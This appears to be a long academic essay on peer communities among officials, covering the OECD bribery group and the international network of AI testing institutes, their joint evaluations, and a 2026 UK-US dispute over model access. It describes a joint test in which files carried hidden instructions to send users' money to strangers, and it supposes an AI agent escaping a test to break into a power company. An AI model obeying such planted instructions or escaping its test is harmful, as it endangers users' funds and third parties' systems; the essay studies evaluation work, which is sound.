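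Former colleagues were less restrained. Pieth, his successor Drago Kos and Nicola Bonucci, who had overseen the drafting of the Convention, were among those who wrote to the US attorney general. According to the International Bar Association's *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*, they argued that weak enforcement over the long term would probably expose American companies to more demands for bribes. On 20 March the British, French and Swiss prosecution services announced a joint anti-corruption taskforce without the Americans. Mondaq's *US Halt on Foreign Anti-Corruption Enforcement Prompts New European Taskforce* treats it as a reaction to the pause. Six weeks is a short time for three governments to reach an agreement, however, so they may also have been preparing the taskforce before the pause.

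Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Autumn Review 2025* (2025) reports that the Justice Department issued new guidelines in June 2025 and in August unsealed its first indictment under the Act since the pause. This does not look like a concession to the group, since the president's order had already called for new guidelines within 180 days. The guidelines also call for prosecutors to consider American economic interests, which Article 5 of the Convention forbids, as Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025) points out.

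The American delegates in Paris had no power to lift the pause, even if they disliked explaining it. They probably lost some standing, but Jongen's survey dates from 2015, and nobody seems to have measured how colleagues regard them now. They may also have kept much of their influence, because it never depended on enforcement alone. A country can also lose its place for reasons unrelated to bribery. The OECD suspended Russia from most of the group's work in 2022 because of the invasion of Ukraine, though the group still monitors its compliance.

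The change may harm the group more than it harms American officials. Several of Jongen's interviewees thought the group could put real pressure on laggards because the United States was so active. A delegate whose government prosecutes nobody can now point to the American change when an American asks why. The group still presses other members. *Switzerland risks diminished role in foreign-bribery enforcement, OECD group says* (MLex, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the group sent a high-level mission to Switzerland, one of the three founders of the new taskforce, to ask for higher fines on companies and protection for whistleblowers.

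The OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (January 2026) again described significant gaps in enforcement and uneven progress between countries. The group's most recent figures are for 2024, so they cannot yet show whether other governments have relaxed enforcement since the American pause.

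## The network of AI safety institutes

The United States has also changed course in a much younger network, whose members test advanced AI systems. This network is not based on a treaty like the Anti-Bribery Convention, and its members do not grade one another's governments. Their staff mostly do technical work together, putting the same questions to the same AI models, comparing the results and writing guidance for other testers.

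Britain launched the first AI safety institute in November 2023, when it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, lists its three original tasks as testing existing AI systems, doing basic safety research and sharing information with other countries. The American institute followed in February 2024, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on AI safety. That November, nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with the American institute as chair. Germany and Italy did not join the network, although they had signed the Seoul agreement, and Kenya joined without having signed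 it.

The Network's mission statement commits its members to work together on research, testing, interpreting test results, and helping more countries take part. None of this involves deciding which models a company may release.

### The ten members

Only the European member, the AI Office, is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that develop general-purpose AI models, and it can fine them. The American body writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) describes it as the federal body responsible for evaluating the most advanced models. The other eight mainly test models, do research and give advice. Even the British institute depends on developers for access to models before release. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI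 developers not share models* summarises a newspaper report that the US government reversed a request in October 2026 that American developers withhold such access.

The members also differ in how much of the testing they do. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports on the Network's three joint tests to record each member's part in them. The last column of the table is an estimate based on the order of names in the third test's report, which credits 70 people.

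| Member | Kind of body | Tests it helped to lead | Tests in which it ran models | People credited on the third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Testing institute | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | Testing and research institute | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Japan | Testing institute | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| United States | Standards office that also tests models | 1 | 1 | Did not take part |
| Australia | Testing institute, formally created later | 0 | 2 | 14 |
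| European Union | Regulator | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| France | Evaluation institute | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| South Korea | Testing institute | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Canada | Research and testing institute | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Kenya | Testing institute | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Australia supplied more people to the third test than any other participant but led no part of it. Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of computing power reserved for it.

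### Three joint tests

In the first test, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta lets anyone download. They looked at its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it made up information that was not in the material it was given. The Americans ran a knowledge test in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Jackson reports that small differences in method could affect the results, so two institutes could give different accounts of the same model even if neither made a mistake.

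The Network published its second test, which covered languages and cybersecurity, in February 2025. For the language part, Singapore gave more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, to see whether they produced harmful answers in ten languages. Another AI model scored the answers, and people then checked the scores. Adan and colleagues report that the scorer and the human reviewers disagreed more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu, at 15.0%. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points, and the models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

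The third test, in July 2025, covered agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a web browser. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, stress that it was meant to find problems with the methods, not to rank models, and they do not name the models tested. Britain led the part on cybersecurity. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 158 tasks in English and eight other languages.

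In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent but a file contained hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third kind, the request was innocent but careless, as when the user might tell the agent to post a file of tweets, one of which contained a password. A safe agent would leave out the password or ask what to do. An agent that refused to post anything would fail, because refusing harmless work did not count as safe.

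Two AI models judged each attempt, and then people did. The testers calculated how often they disagreed:

discrepancy rate = (tasks on which the person and the judging model disagree) ÷ (tasks the person could classify)

The judging models' rate of disagreement with human reviewers ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the model, and in most risk categories it was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If people could classify all 158 tasks, those rates would mean about 24 to 65 disagreements. The true rates may be higher, because the reviewers could see the models' verdicts and may sometimes have gone along with them. One of the two judging models officially supports only English, so it was likely to do poorly in other languages.

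The institutes also had to settle questions that nobody had answered before. A task is fairly easy to translate, but an agent's tools are code, and the participants had to discuss which parts of it a programmer in each country would write in the local language. They changed their methods in response to the second test, for example by using two judging models instead of one.

Adan and colleagues criticize how the Network divides this work, arguing that taking part in tests that other institutes lead does not give an institute the ability to run an evaluation on its own terms. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them by its own rules.

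Letting one institute run everything makes good technical sense, since the pilot had shown that small differences in method can change the results. National income alone does not explain the division of work, because Canada, a rich country, did much the same work as Kenya. Adan and colleagues also acknowledge that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' and do not show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to do more.

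The Network had published no fourth test by October 2026, but two members continued the work on their own. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the Singaporean and Korean institutes followed up the third test by giving agents 12 routine office tasks, such as onboarding a new employee, to see whether they leaked information even when no attacker was trying to steal it. Each institute contributed scenarios and scoring criteria, a more equal division of work than in the larger tests.

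### New names and a new mandate

In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name.

The American body was the only member absent from the third joint test, a month after it changed its name. The timing suggests, but does not prove, a connection. The centre stayed in the Network, and in December 2025 it hosted the other members in San Diego, where they confirmed that the group would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took on the new role of coordinator. The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and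 evaluations driven forward* (2025), attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

The new name fairly describes what the members had been doing, since all three joint tests were largely about how to measure. It also made it easier for the Americans to stay in the group, because measurement fits the centre's new mandate better than safety does. The members may have considered this, though the announcement does not mention it.

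Two public statements from the months after San Diego describe the Network differently. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the Network's purpose as finding "shared ways to understand these systems" and building internationally recognised methods for measuring them. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) also praises good measurement, but adds that the American centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

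These aims are compatible on most technical questions. American companies make many of the most advanced models, and they would rather face one well-designed test than ten different ones. An American evaluator who wants her foreign colleagues to adopt her method can therefore serve both her government and the science. These aims could conflict if a joint test found a serious fault in an American product and she had to decide whether to put her name to the result. The third test would not have put her in that position even if she had taken part, because it did not name its models.

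The statement is also weak evidence about how American staff behave in meetings. NIST wrote it for an American audience, under an administration that expects agencies to justify their international work. Other members pursue national interests too, even if they say so more politely. Diplomats in Brussels defended their countries' interests every day and still followed the committee's informal rules.

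### From San Diego to Seoul

The members also met in Vancouver before the change of name, planned to meet at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and met in Seoul in July 2026. The San Diego and Seoul meetings each took place alongside a large AI research conference, and people from companies attended both. At least some of the same officials have taken part in the network's activities more than once. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a photograph from Vancouver naming nine representatives, including Akiko Murakami, who also contributed to the third joint test.

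In San Diego the members found that they agreed on some basic principles, which few scientists would object to. Testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They should state how uncertain the results are, consider different languages and cultures, and write their main findings so that a policymaker can understand them.

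The network's members left five questions open, and three members later each published a paper on one of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the papers. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole product instead of only the model inside it. Canada's institute argued that testers should tell other testers as much as possible about each evaluation while withholding sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons. France's institute advised institutes with little time or money to decide first what result would change somebody's decision, and to start with quick tests. The other two questions were whether every test should rest on a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm, and how much freedom testers should have to depart from a standard report format.

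In July 2026 the Network's members completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not develop, and covers tests that a computer can score. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Many of the results that would most worry a government come from these kinds of tests. The members plan more guidance, particularly on agents.

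The document relies heavily on draft guidance from NIST, which it cites repeatedly. NIST had said in February that the consensus reached in San Diego reflected many of the American centre's efforts. Rules also spread from stronger agencies to weaker ones in the networks that Raustiala studied. But Britain supplied some of the methods here too, and the other members may simply have thought that both countries' drafts were good.

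### Keeping the last questions hidden

Following this guidance can take a lot of work. For example, a model's score depends on how the tester phrases the instructions and adjusts the settings, so testers usually try several versions to find out what the model can do. The Network advises them to do this on different questions from the ones they use for the final result, and calls not doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

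Suppose an institute has 200 chemistry questions. Following the Network's rough proportions, it could divide them into three sets that do not overlap:

- 4 questions for exploration, on which staff read the model's answers one by one (the Network suggests 2 to 5);
- 146 questions for tuning, on which they compare different instructions and settings (70–80% of the total);
- 50 questions for the final evaluation, which they do not look at until they have finished tuning (20–30%).

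Now suppose the staff write 20 versions of the instructions, and that none of them is really better than the others. With every version, the model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. Its scores on the 146 tuning questions will still vary by luck, with a standard deviation of:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 146) ≈ 0.04, or 4 percentage points

If the 20 scores vary independently, the highest will typically be nearly two standard deviations above the average, at about 68%. An institute that reported this score would exaggerate the model's ability by eight points. The winning version's expected score on the 50 hidden questions is 60%, because it was not chosen for its performance on them.

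This makes the result less precise. With only 50 hidden questions, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. To reduce it to 5 points, the institute would need about 370 hidden questions, or nearly 1,500 in total at the same proportions. The Network says that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the size of each set matters more, so an institute with plenty of questions could use a smaller share for tuning.

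The institute also has to be able to run the model as often as it likes. Testing twenty versions on 146 questions produces 2,920 answers before the final evaluation begins, and the Network recommends asking each question more than once. Staff should record every version they tried and why they rejected it. An institute that only receives another institute's results, as Kenya and Canada did in the joint tests, cannot do any of this itself. The Network does not say which steps a tester with little money should prioritize.

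The guidance is voluntary and includes no procedure for checking whether the members' own institutes follow it. Colleagues abroad could check the size of the three sets and read the records, if the institute shared them. They would find it much harder to tell whether somebody had looked at the last 50 questions too early.

### Agreements between two institutes

Some of the closest contact takes place outside the Network's meetings. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together, largely by sharing what their institutes had learned. This cooperation continued after the change in the American mandate. The British institute and the renamed American centre have since written a joint paper on how to analyse test records, and the best-practice document cites it.

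In 2026 Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with Australia, which had taken part in the Network since 2024 but had only just created its own AI safety institute. According to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*, the two institutes will share what they learn about new AI capabilities, do joint research and develop best practice for testing. The memorandum also provides for staff exchanges. An Australian who spent some months at the British institute would see how her colleagues chose their tests and what they did when a result looked wrong, details that published reports seldom include. The exchanges may not have begun, and their value will depend on how many people go and for how long.

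Britain has similar agreements with AI research bodies in other major economies. Such agreements can deepen cooperation between the best-equipped institutes while leaving the others further behind. But pairs can also form without Britain or the United States, as Singapore and South Korea did for their evaluation.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026 nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The declaration recognises that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare. The signatories agreed to create a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public repository. In San Diego, the Network's members had been unable to agree on how flexible a standard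 report should be.

Of the Network's ten members, only Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed. The United States and the European Union did not, although Finland, France and the Netherlands signed individually. The companies promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them wide discretion over which institutes may test their models and when.

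## Whether AI institute and ministry staff could form a peer community

Both companies and governments have a say in which institutes may test the companies' models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, and in October it withdrew the request. The British and American institutes had worked together since 2024, so the dispute can help show whether good relations between testers affect what their governments do.

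### The dispute over access

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September, before the 24th | Anthropic does not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledges this in a letter to a parliamentary committee |
| 22 September | Prime Minister Andy Burnham meets President Trump in New York, on a trip during which he promotes the institute |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request |
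| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed it |
| 12 October | Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announces that the institute will be able to test new models before release |

The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said that with every new frontier model, the government wanted to review the model and secure its own systems before partners saw it. Yet de Zoete had told MPs that his institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the Americans had finished reviewing Astra early enough for the British to test it before release, or the policy was less uniform than the official suggested.

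A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that Britain got its access back after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption lasted longer for Anthropic's models, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when Politico published its story.

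The known lobbying took place between politicians and executives. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats the Telegraph's account, in which Narayan lobbied for the reversal. NDTV Profit reports that Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives. The White House may also have been changing its approach for other reasons. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. The Business Times treats the reversal as part of a softer American line on international safety work.

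De Zoete's letter is the only documented step by anyone at the institute, and he addressed it to British MPs. The press accounts of the reversal do not mention the American centre's staff. Those staff may have argued for their British colleagues in private, and journalists would probably not have heard about it. They may also have carried out the reviews that delayed the models, since testing the most advanced models is their job.

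One episode with so many possible causes can't show whether standing among testers helped to end the dispute. To show that it did, a researcher would need evidence such as a memo, dated before the ministers began lobbying, in which an American tester warned her superiors that the request was making her British colleagues trust her less. The researcher would also need evidence that somebody with authority acted on the warning.

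The episode does count against the more optimistic idea that close ties between institutes protect their joint work from politics. Two and a half years of cooperation did not prevent the request. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Meetings and careers

Members of the Network met only four or five times between November 2024 and July 2026, while Coreper's ambassadors would have met about 80 times. Testers on a joint evaluation have more contact, because they have to settle dozens of small questions about translation and scoring between meetings. Most of that contact is among the few institutes that run the models.

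Ambassadors also stayed in Coreper for five years on average. The oldest institute in the Network turned three in November 2026, so nobody has worked there that long. Some of its staff will leave before reaching five years, because companies want to hire the same people and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, pay them more. A tester who moves to a company may keep her foreign friends but can no longer change what her institute does.

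Frequent contact with foreign colleagues would matter little if the staff cared more about other people's opinions. A young central banker in Bishkek in the 1990s had almost nobody at home who could judge her work, whereas an AI tester in London has plenty of people nearby who can, at universities, non-profit testing groups and AI companies. Many of the tester's co-workers used to work in such places and may want to return.

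Companies also control the unreleased models that institute staff need, and a foreign official's good opinion can't get staff access to them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on goodwill. In his letter to MPs, de Zoete credited the institute's "trusted relationships" for its ability to test important models.

Several foreign institutes and independent testers, however, already use Inspect, the open-source testing tool that the British institute built. The British engineers must know which foreign colleagues use their work and what those colleagues complain about, and engineers tend to care about that. But the spread of the tool is poor evidence that standing matters. Inspect is free and saves a new institute months of programming, so even an institute indifferent to British opinion would have good reason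 to adopt it, and its adoption may be no more than what Johnston calls mimicking.

The different audiences will often admire the same things, such as a careful method or an honest account of what went wrong, so it is hard to tell which audience a tester is trying to please. The audiences would disagree when an institute found a serious fault that a company wanted to keep quiet. Foreign testers would presumably respect a colleague who published it, but the company might not invite her back.

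### What colleagues can see

On 1 December 2026 the British institute published the results of Zero Energy, a cyberattack test that simulates the computer network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The test took five months to build. The first time the institute used it, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also solved it. The simulated company had no defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards.

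A tester in Singapore could learn all this from the institute's blog, but not whether the network had a flaw that made it easier than intended. To find that out, she would need London to send her a copy of the simulation and OpenAI to give her a version of the model with the safeguards off. The institute also wrote that the models' abilities "likely exceed what we have shared", which suggests that it saw more than it described. Secrecy is sensible because a full account might help an attacker, but it leaves foreign colleagues with little evidence beyond the institute's own statements.

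Institute staff can check one another's work much better on models that anyone can download. The AI Security Institute has found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute with enough computing power could repeat a British test on these models without permission from a company or government. If the results differed, staff at both institutes would want to know why. Such checks would show whose work is careful, but they would come several months too late to inform decisions about releasing the newest models.

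Institutes that exchange staff can see more than this. But a visitor bound by her hosts' confidentiality rules could affect their standing in the wider Network only as far as those rules let her explain her opinion of them.

### A standard to fall short of

Officials can lose their colleagues' respect for breaking a rule only if they and their colleagues have agreed on it. The Network's members have agreed on how to run tests that a computer can score, and a tester who used the final questions to tune her instructions would now be breaking written guidance. That guidance does not cover tests of agents, so the institute's peers have no common rules for tests like Zero Energy, which produced the institute's most alarming published result of the year.

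They also have not agreed on when a result is bad enough to require a warning. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement, which 22 political leaders endorsed, asking UN members to explore a new institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement does not specify the thresholds. The signatories include leaders from Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, which are all members of the Network, but none from Britain, France or the United States.

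Britain is trying to fill some of the gap. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham wants governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the group in 2027. He has proposed four principles. Humans should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. AI should serve the public good.

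Most of these would be duties for companies. If the duty to report a model's dangers to the public falls on the developer, an institute can't breach it. For peer pressure to work on the testers, they would need rules about their own conduct, such as how soon to publish a serious finding, whether to name the company, and what to tell other members in confidence. The Paris declaration comes closest to this, because its signatories promised to publish their non-sensitive results in a standard format, but it lets each signatory decide what is sensitive.

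Other members may also see standards written in London at a prime minister's request as British foreign policy. The Basel Committee's members, by contrast, spend years negotiating a standard before anyone grades them on it. That is slow, but a supervisor who then falls short can't easily say that someone else wrote the standard.

### What an adviser can decide

The British institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It cannot stop a company from releasing a model. In the access dispute, it could not obtain models without help from ministers.

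The institute's advice can still have considerable influence. On 29 November 2026 its two directors wrote to Burnham about the growing use of AI to build new AI models, and the institute published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (reported in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

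The letter may have done more to strengthen an existing policy than to create a new one. Burnham was already promoting international AI standards at the United Nations two months earlier, and a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry had taken services offline the week before. He said AI had assisted the attack. Nothing suggests that the directors wrote the letter with foreign testers in mind, but it shows how a body with no formal powers can reach a decision-maker who is willing to listen.

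The institute has much more freedom over its own work. Its staff can choose which tests to run, how to divide their questions and how much of their method to publish, usually without asking a minister. Concern for their standing among foreign colleagues could easily affect these choices. I use invented figures to illustrate how much this freedom matters. If each of the first four links held three times in four, independently of the others, all four would hold about 32% of the time (0.75⁴), and so would the whole claim where the institute can decide alone. Where it has to change its government's mind and succeeds one time in ten, the whole claim would hold about 3% of the time.

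Unlike the other members, the European AI Office can fine companies. If its officials came to care what testers in Singapore or London thought of them, they might apply the law to a company more or less strictly. Their superiors in the Commission would still have a say, as would the courts.

### Ministries

*Three Pathways to Global Standards* (2015), by the international lawyer Stavros Gadinis, treats networks of regulators and networks of ministries as separate types. The distinction is useful here because everyone known to have influenced the access dispute worked in or above a ministry. Ministry officials are much closer than the testers to the decisions that matter, such as who may see a model or whether to propose a law, so they do better on the last of the five links.

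Ministry officials do worse on most of the other conditions for a peer community. An official may handle AI for two years and then move to fisheries. Her career depends on ministers and senior colleagues at home, who reward her for getting what the government wants. Foreign counterparts can see whether her country signed a declaration, but they know the decision wasn't hers, so they have little reason to think less of her if it didn't sign.

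The Paris meeting of November 2026 shows how little one gathering can do. The US Treasury Secretary attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), as did leaders of several countries that signed. The United States did not sign, and BetaKit reports that Google and Meta did not either. A cabinet member who serves a president opposed to worldwide AI rules would lose far more by signing than by disappointing the other guests. Perhaps officials who had prepared such meetings together for ten years would have found a text the Americans could accept. Coreper's ambassadors often found texts their governments could accept, although they had about as little freedom to ignore their instructions.

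Ministries and agencies can also compete with each other. *Transnational Bureaucratic Politics* (Bach et al., 2016) treats European networks as arenas for this rivalry. An agency that learns things abroad which its ministry doesn't know becomes harder to overrule, so the ministry has a reason to send its own people or supervise the agency closely. The British institute has less room to compete with its ministry than an independent regulator would, because it is part of that ministry.

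In Washington the rivals are further apart. The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department, while the request about British access came from a White House office. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has been the most prominent American voice on AI talks with China. He has also disagreed with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, about restrictions on AI chips, though he played this down when asked, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A tester at the centre who wanted to keep a promise to foreign colleagues might need the agreement of Commerce, the Treasury and the White House. The British Foreign Office took two decades to get the agreement it needed on the Genocide Convention from just one other department, the Home Office.

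Officials with little autonomy can sometimes change their governments' positions. Coreper's ambassadors had no more legal power than the delegates to the Working Group on Bribery, but they could reach a minister before a deadline, and the minister trusted them. The directors of the British institute seem to have had such access in November 2026, though a change of prime minister could end it.

### China

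China attended the Bletchley summit in 2023 but has never belonged to the Network. Its companies make some of the best open models, so members test Chinese systems but have no Chinese colleagues to discuss the results with. China seems unlikely to join at present, since its officials would hardly expect a warm welcome while the American centre gives countering authoritarian influence as one of its reasons for taking part.

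China's main official contact on the subject is directly with the United States. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that week, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold the dialogue regularly, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

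Before that round, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked what would count as an incident and "who sits at each end" of the channel. His second question matters more for a peer community, because trade negotiators or duty officers answering the calls may never talk about how to test a model. Testers who had spent a few years comparing methods would each have some idea of whether the other was telling the truth.

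Honesty could matter a great deal in such a call. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's computers. The American official says it was an accident and her government did not order it. Her Chinese counterpart has to advise his superiors within hours, and her record with him may be the best evidence he has of whether she is telling the truth. Her standing with him would be useful here even if it never changed a law in either country.

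Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the more general Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate better about safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes promises of closer cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips. These accounts concern the leaders, and it is unclear whether specialists from the two countries also met.

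So far this is diplomacy between presidents and trade officials, who hardly form a peer community. One could develop if the talks become technical enough that each government has to send people who understand the tests. China's arms control experts gained influence in Beijing in much this way, but China did not sign the test ban until 16 years after it joined the Geneva talks. Open models might speed up the process, because American and Chinese testers could run the same test on DeepSeek's latest release and compare results without either government sharing secrets.

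### Should officials form such a community?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri make the most detailed case for giving the British institute a larger international role. They think it is well placed to act as an "honest broker" on technical questions because it has technical staff and belongs to neither AI superpower. They would like it to lead research on tracing what AI agents do and on verification, or ways for one party to check another's claims about its AI systems. Common tools such as Inspect would lower costs for new testers. They also warn against spreading the institute's staff too thin.

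The 22 leaders who signed the September statement wanted more shared expertise for a different reason. They want countries in every region to have access to trusted testing, so that the benefits of AI do not go only to those that already have it. Adan and colleagues' criticism of the joint tests is relevant to that goal. A community in which Singapore and Britain run the models and Kenya contributes questions spreads contacts between countries faster than the ability to test models.

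Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". That objection applies more to Burnham's plans than to the Network's joint tests, because a network of testers regulates nothing. But behind it is a serious worry that officials who want one another's respect may start to serve their profession instead of the public. Voters can't remove a foreign colleague whose opinion has become too important.

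Coreper is the best reason to take this seriously. When an ambassador had his colleagues exaggerate their opposition, his minister agreed to a compromise because of a misleading report, though the compromise itself may well have been a good one. Similarly, an AI institute that wanted a larger budget could ask friends abroad to describe a test result as more alarming than they thought it was, and few ministers would be able to tell.

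Technical standards can also hide political choices. Suppose the institutes agree that a model is too dangerous to release if it raises an amateur's chance of making a weapon from 1% to 2%. Measuring the increase is a job for scientists, but voters may reasonably disagree with experts, and with voters in other countries, about how much risk to accept in return for the benefits. A parliament may never discuss the threshold if the institutes present it as agreed international best practice.

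Advisory institutes are less of a threat than independent central banks in this respect, because elected politicians still have to act on the advice. Contact with foreign institutes can also make a minister less dependent on his own institute. If ten institutes have tested a model and two of them disagree with the rest, he can ask why. This works only if the institutes publish their disagreements, and a group whose members value harmony may prefer to settle them in private. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that widening the British institute's remit would take "a conscious political decision", and the same rule should apply to its international work. Parliament can also ask questions, and de Zoete's letter about Mythos 5.1 shows that MPs sometimes get useful answers.

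An institute can also be too obedient to its government. Burnham asked the British institute to publish its warning and is relying on it to draft the standards he will promote at the G20. A director in that position might hesitate to publish a result that embarrassed Burnham. Foreign colleagues who would notice her silence could give her a reason to publish, which would benefit voters. Concern for standing abroad could therefore make an institute more or less accountable, depending on whether its foreign colleagues admire candour or agreement.

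### What would count as evidence

The clearest sign that standing among foreign colleagues matters would be an institute publishing a finding that its own government disliked, after its peers had published similar ones. The November letter is not an example, because the prime minister wanted people to read it. De Zoete's admission that his institute had not received Mythos 5.1 was less welcome to the government, which was promoting the institute abroad. But he was speaking to MPs, and British officials must give MPs honest answers whatever their foreign colleagues think.

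A convincing case would need a dated record showing that the institute or its ministry first meant to keep the finding quiet, and that staff discussed what colleagues abroad had done. The finding must also not have been about to come out anyway, for example in a company's own report. Even then, the institute might have published because it had learned from its peers that publishing did no harm, rather than because it was worried about its standing with them. Its private advice to ministers could help to show which explanation is right. An institute that had learned the value of candour should be as frank in that advice as in its publications, whereas one worried about its standing would have changed mainly what its colleagues could read.

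Statistics will be of limited help. Suppose a researcher applied van der Heijden and Schalk's measure of exposure to the Network and counted all ten members as one another's partners. If four of them have published an unwelcome finding, each of the other six has the same exposure:

4 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.44

If all the institutes have the same exposure, a researcher cannot estimate its effect by comparing them. The researcher could instead count only close partners, meaning institutes that exchange staff or have run a test together. An institute whose two close partners had both published would have an exposure of 1, and one whose close partners had not published would have an exposure of 0. Exposure would then vary somewhat, but ten institutes are too few for reliable estimates, so most of the evidence will have to come from careful histories of particular decisions.

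Several smaller observations would also help:

| Observation | It would point to standing if | Explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| An institute starts keeping its final test questions hidden once colleagues can inspect its records | It stays careless in tests that colleagues never see | It learned that the method gives better results |
| An institute changes its practice after a member of staff spends time abroad | The practice lapses when contact with the host ends | She brought back a skill that the institute lacked |
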